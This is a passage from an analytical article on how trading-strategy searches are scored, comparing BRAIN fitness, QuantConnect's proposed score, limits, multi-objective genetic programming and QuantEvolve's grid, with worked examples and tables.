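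Without the floor, this penalty would produce absurd scores. A strategy that traded 0.1% of its holdings each day would score 11 times as high. Turnover of 12.5% a day corresponds to holding a position for eight days. *101 Formulaic Alphas* (Kakushadze, Lauprete and Tulchinsky, 2015) lists 101 formulas from real trading with average holding periods of about 0.6 to 6.4 days, so all of them would be above the floor. Ye and colleagues' five strategies trade only 5% to 10% of their holdings a day, so trading a little more or less would not change their penalty.

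Trading less may not mean earning less. Kakushadze and Tulchinsky (2015) studied 4,000 real portfolios of US stocks and found no significant relationship between turnover and return. This supports favouring strategies that trade less when comparing unrelated ones, but it doesn't show that a given strategy can drop profitable trades without reducing its profit.

Moving the same money into more volatile bets also raises fitness if the Sharpe ratio stays the same. Multiplying every position doesn't help, because BRAIN measures return against the amount invested. Ye and colleagues' best strategy has a fitness of 9.50, twice the 4.73 of the next best. Its Sharpe ratio is only 15% higher (3.48 against 3.03), but its volatility works out at 27% a year against 10%. The higher Sharpe ratio alone would have raised fitness by 23%, and the higher volatility alone by 63%.

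QuantConnect, another platform for trading algorithms, proposed a score that rewards turnover instead. It used the Sortino ratio and the return divided by the maximum drawdown. The examples that users posted fit this formula:

score = (turnover factor × (s(Sortino) + s(return ÷ drawdown)) + 10) ÷ 20

s(x) = 5x ÷ √(10 + x²)

The function s keeps each ratio between −5 and 5, so one very large ratio can't dominate the score. The turnover factor rises from 0 to 1 as the strategy's average daily trading approaches the value of the account. Jared Broad of QuantConnect said this factor was meant to check whether a strategy traded often enough for its results to be statistically meaningful. He wanted to exclude strategies that had simply bought Apple shares in 1998.

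Users quickly found a way to game it. A strategy can hold an index fund, sell it each day and buy it back a minute later. One user's version scored 60 out of 100, although the extra trades showed no skill. The same user compared two strategies. One was a day-trading strategy with a Sortino ratio of 0.35 and a return-to-drawdown ratio of 0.25. The other traded every two weeks and had ratios of 2 and 1.5. The day-trading strategy scored 0.55, and the slower one scored 0.52 despite being much better.

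Broad included drawdown because the Sortino ratio averages losses and can hide a single 50% fall in a strategy with 99% perfect trades. Including drawdown helps only if the fall is in the record, as with the crash seller described earlier. In the version that went live, QuantConnect shifted the scale so that a strategy that never trades scored 0 instead of 0.5.

### Setting limits instead of weights

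A designer can also rank by one measure and reject any strategy that fails a limit on another. BRAIN also sets such limits, including a correlation below 0.70 with earlier submissions and a sufficient Sharpe ratio on a smaller set of stocks. In Ye and colleagues' results, the Sharpe limit is about 43% of the strategy's overall Sharpe ratio, and their five strategies reach 47% to 53%. Once a strategy passes, making it safer does not improve its rank.

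A drawdown limit is a good defence against oversized positions. If scaling is free, a strategy enlarged until it just reaches a limit D earns:

profit = (profit ÷ maximum drawdown) × D

Ranking by profit under a drawdown limit is then the same as ranking by the Calmar ratio. If larger trades cost more, the limit still applies and profit reflects the extra cost. But drawdown depends on one bad stretch of history, so a search through hundreds of candidates will find some that avoided it by luck.

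A minimum number of trades, like the one Mao and colleagues use, is easier to evade. A strategy that makes five trades of $100,000 can add 95 trades of $1 and pass a minimum of 100. The owner can prevent this by counting trades according to size:

effective number of trades = (sum of trade sizes)² ÷ sum of squared trade sizes

For 100 equal trades this gives 100, but for the padded record it gives 5.

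### Three strategies under five scores

Three invented strategies, each with a $100,000 account and a one-year record, show how much the choice of formula matters. The sparse strategy earns 0.8% on each of five days and does nothing on the other 247. The sound strategy makes $24,000 before market impact and loses $9,000 to it. The oversized strategy is the sound one with every position four times as large. It makes $96,000 before impact and loses $72,000 to it. It would earn slightly more, with less risk, if its positions were a fifth smaller.

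| | Sparse | Oversized | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $4,000 | $24,000 | $15,000 |
| Volatility | 1.8% | 40% | 10% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.26 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Sortino ratio | Infinite | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Maximum drawdown | 0% | 40% | 8% |
| Daily trading ÷ account | 4% | 100% | 25% |
| Assets on which it beats the market | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Trades | 5 | 120 | 120 |

Ranking by profit alone would select the oversized strategy, while ranking by the Sharpe ratio alone would select the sparse one. The next table uses cash that earns no interest as the benchmark, so the information ratio equals the Sharpe ratio. BRAIN's formula measures profit and trading relative to the money invested, which is $400,000 for the oversized strategy. The last row ranks strategies by profit but excludes any with fewer than 30 trades or a drawdown above 20%.

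| Score | Sparse | Oversized | Sound | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantEvolve | 4.52 | 0.80 | 2.92 | Sparse |
| AlgoEvolve, return as a fraction | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.35 | Sound |
| BRAIN fitness | 1.28 | 0.29 | 1.16 | Sparse |
| QuantConnect proposal | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.57 | Oversized |
| Profit with limits | Rejected | Rejected | $15,000 | Sound |

Small changes to the formulas reverse several of these results. If AlgoEvolve's formula takes return in percent, the oversized strategy wins by 16.95 to 10.74. BRAIN's floor lowers the sparse strategy's fitness from 2.27 to 1.28, which is not quite enough to put the sound strategy first, but a floor of 16% would be. Broad considered requiring daily trading of 30% of the account instead of 100%, which would raise the sound strategy's QuantConnect score to 0.73, ahead of the other two.

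The limits in the last row work well partly because they target the two faults built into this example, too few trades and oversized positions. They would not reject a strategy with another fault, such as relying on impossible fills.

### Keeping the objectives apart

A search can also keep the measures separate and combine them only after it has finished. Long, Kampouridis and Papastylianou (2025) tested this in *Multi-objective genetic programming-based algorithmic trading* with a system called MOO3. It evolves rules for buying a stock and judges them on total return, average return per trade, and risk, measured as the standard deviation of returns across trades.

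As with the Pareto selection described earlier, the search favours rules on the Pareto front, which no other rule dominates by being better on one objective and no worse on the rest. Among equally ranked rules, it prefers those with few close neighbours, so that the front keeps a variety of trade-offs. Only at the end does a formula pick one rule:

score = (total return + 1)^a × (average trade return + 1)^b ÷ (risk + 1)^c

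Long and colleagues first rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 within the front. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. For comparison, they ran an ordinary search that used the same formula as its fitness function throughout. They ran both searches 50 times on the price history of each of 100 stocks and ten indexes, and tested the chosen rules on the last two years of a ten-year record.

| Weight in the formula | Return, one score | Return, separate objectives | Sharpe ratio, one score | Sharpe ratio, separate objectives |
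|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total and average return | 38.8% | 51.9% | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| Average return and risk | 11.9% | 29.5% | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Total return and risk | 40.1% | 41.6% | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| All three | 44.7% | 50.5% | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Total return only | 47.4% | 61.3% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average return only | 29.5% | 48.3% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Risk only | 3.2% | 15.2% | 0.10 | 0.65 |

Keeping the objectives apart gave a higher average return in all seven cases and a higher Sharpe ratio in six, but the evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. Long and colleagues ran 21 tests, comparing total return, average trade return and risk for each weighting. Ten differences are significant by their printed p-values, though their text says nine. The gain in total return is significant in only three cases, and in all three the formula gives total return no weight.

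The one lower Sharpe ratio probably results from how they calculate it. They divide the average trade return across the 110 histories by its spread, so an unusually good result for one stock can lower the ratio. In the return-only case, one history had an average trade return of 44%, while the overall average was 3.3%. Leaving out that history would raise the ratio from 0.66 to about 0.96, above the ordinary search's 0.79.

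Variety among the rules probably helps a search with three objectives do better on one of them than a search for that objective alone, since a rule that looks mediocre now may lead to a better one later. Ties may also matter. A rule that made a single trade has no spread of returns, so a search that minimises only risk gives a profitable single trade the same score as a losing one. When rules are ranked by Pareto dominance, the more profitable of the two dominates the other.

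Rules that rarely trade can still do well on two of MOO3's three objectives, because two lucky trades with similar gains give a high average return and almost no measured risk. The third objective, total return, favours rules that make more profitable trades, because it adds up the gains from every trade. The system can't be used to study oversized positions, because every trade uses all the available capital and the simulation leaves out market impact.

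QuantEvolve keeps its single score but limits which strategies compete on it. Its search sorts strategies into a grid by type, trading frequency, drawdown, Sharpe ratio, Sortino ratio and total return. Each cell stores only its best strategy, and a new strategy must beat only the one in its own cell. A strategy that makes five lucky trades therefore can't displace one that makes 500. Half the time, the search picks the parent of the next strategy at random from the grid's strategies in one subpopulation, so a strategy that trades often has the same chance as a higher-scoring one that trades rarely.

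Yun and colleagues tested the grid by changing the number of divisions along each dimension. With 16 divisions, the strategy from generation 150 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.52 on test data and returned 256%. With one division, so that all strategies competed directly, the figures were 1.12 and 150%. A finer grid didn't always help, since four divisions gave 1.06 and 135%. Over a three-year test, chance moves a Sharpe ratio by about 0.6 in either direction, although strategies that trade the same six stocks are partly affected by the same chance movements.

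The grid divides the range between the lowest and highest values into equal parts, so one extreme strategy can force the others into a few groups. If one strategy trades 8,000 times a year and the rest trade fewer than 500 times, a grid with 16 divisions puts all the rest in the same frequency group. Yun and colleagues pick the final strategy by its combined score on validation data, so a strategy that rarely trades can still win unless the owner chooses from a particular cell.

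*Navigating the Alpha Jungle* (2025) describes a search in which a language model improves each formula using separate scores for predictive power, stability, turnover, novelty and risk of overfitting. Separate scores show the model which fault to fix, which a single low score doesn't. A language model also judges the overfitting risk, from the formula's complexity and history. This score deserves less trust, since the search could end up producing formulas that only look simple. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AlphaBench, in which language models were close to random at judging the quality of trading signals.

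### When a check becomes part of the score

Adding a measure to the score usually improves the winner's result on that measure, but it also makes the improvement less informative. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and differ only by luck on two independent measures, A and B. If a search picks the candidate with the highest A, its A will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Its B will be average, which is a sign that nothing has improved. If the search ranks by A + B instead, the winner will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average on both. The two results seem to confirm each other, although the winner is no better than the rest.

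In practice, performance measures are rarely independent. A lucky year raises both profit and the Sharpe ratio, so the Sharpe ratio is an imperfect check even when the search doesn't use it. It can still help detect a particular fault, such as profit that rose only because positions were larger. Kvasiuk and colleagues could use the Sharpe and Calmar ratios to check MadEvolve's profit gains because the search had ranked those strategies by profit alone. If the score had included all three measures, the search could have picked strategies whose ratios were high by luck in 2024, and only results from the test period could have revealed this.

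In Ye and colleagues' system, a separate language model reviews each finished report. It originally warned if a formula was too similar to earlier ones, but Ye and colleagues later moved this test into the search, which now discards formulas with a correlation above 0.85 before ranking them. This saves effort, but the review no longer shows how often the search produces near-copies. Using its other checks, the reviewer still gave two of 24 reports a score of zero, one because the formula didn't match its explanation and the other because its results belonged to a different candidate.

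Ye and colleagues argue that an outside platform is a stronger test than data they hold back themselves, because they can't change its simulator or its grades. That prevents tampering, but luck can still raise the score. Each round of their search simulates 31 versions of its candidates on the same data from 2019 to 2023, and a new submission has to beat the best score among its ancestors. The strategy with a fitness of 9.50 is the best result of that selection, and its fitness in single years ranged from 2.59 to 18.28. BRAIN also tracks submitted strategies on data outside that period, and those results would be a much better test of whether the strategy works.
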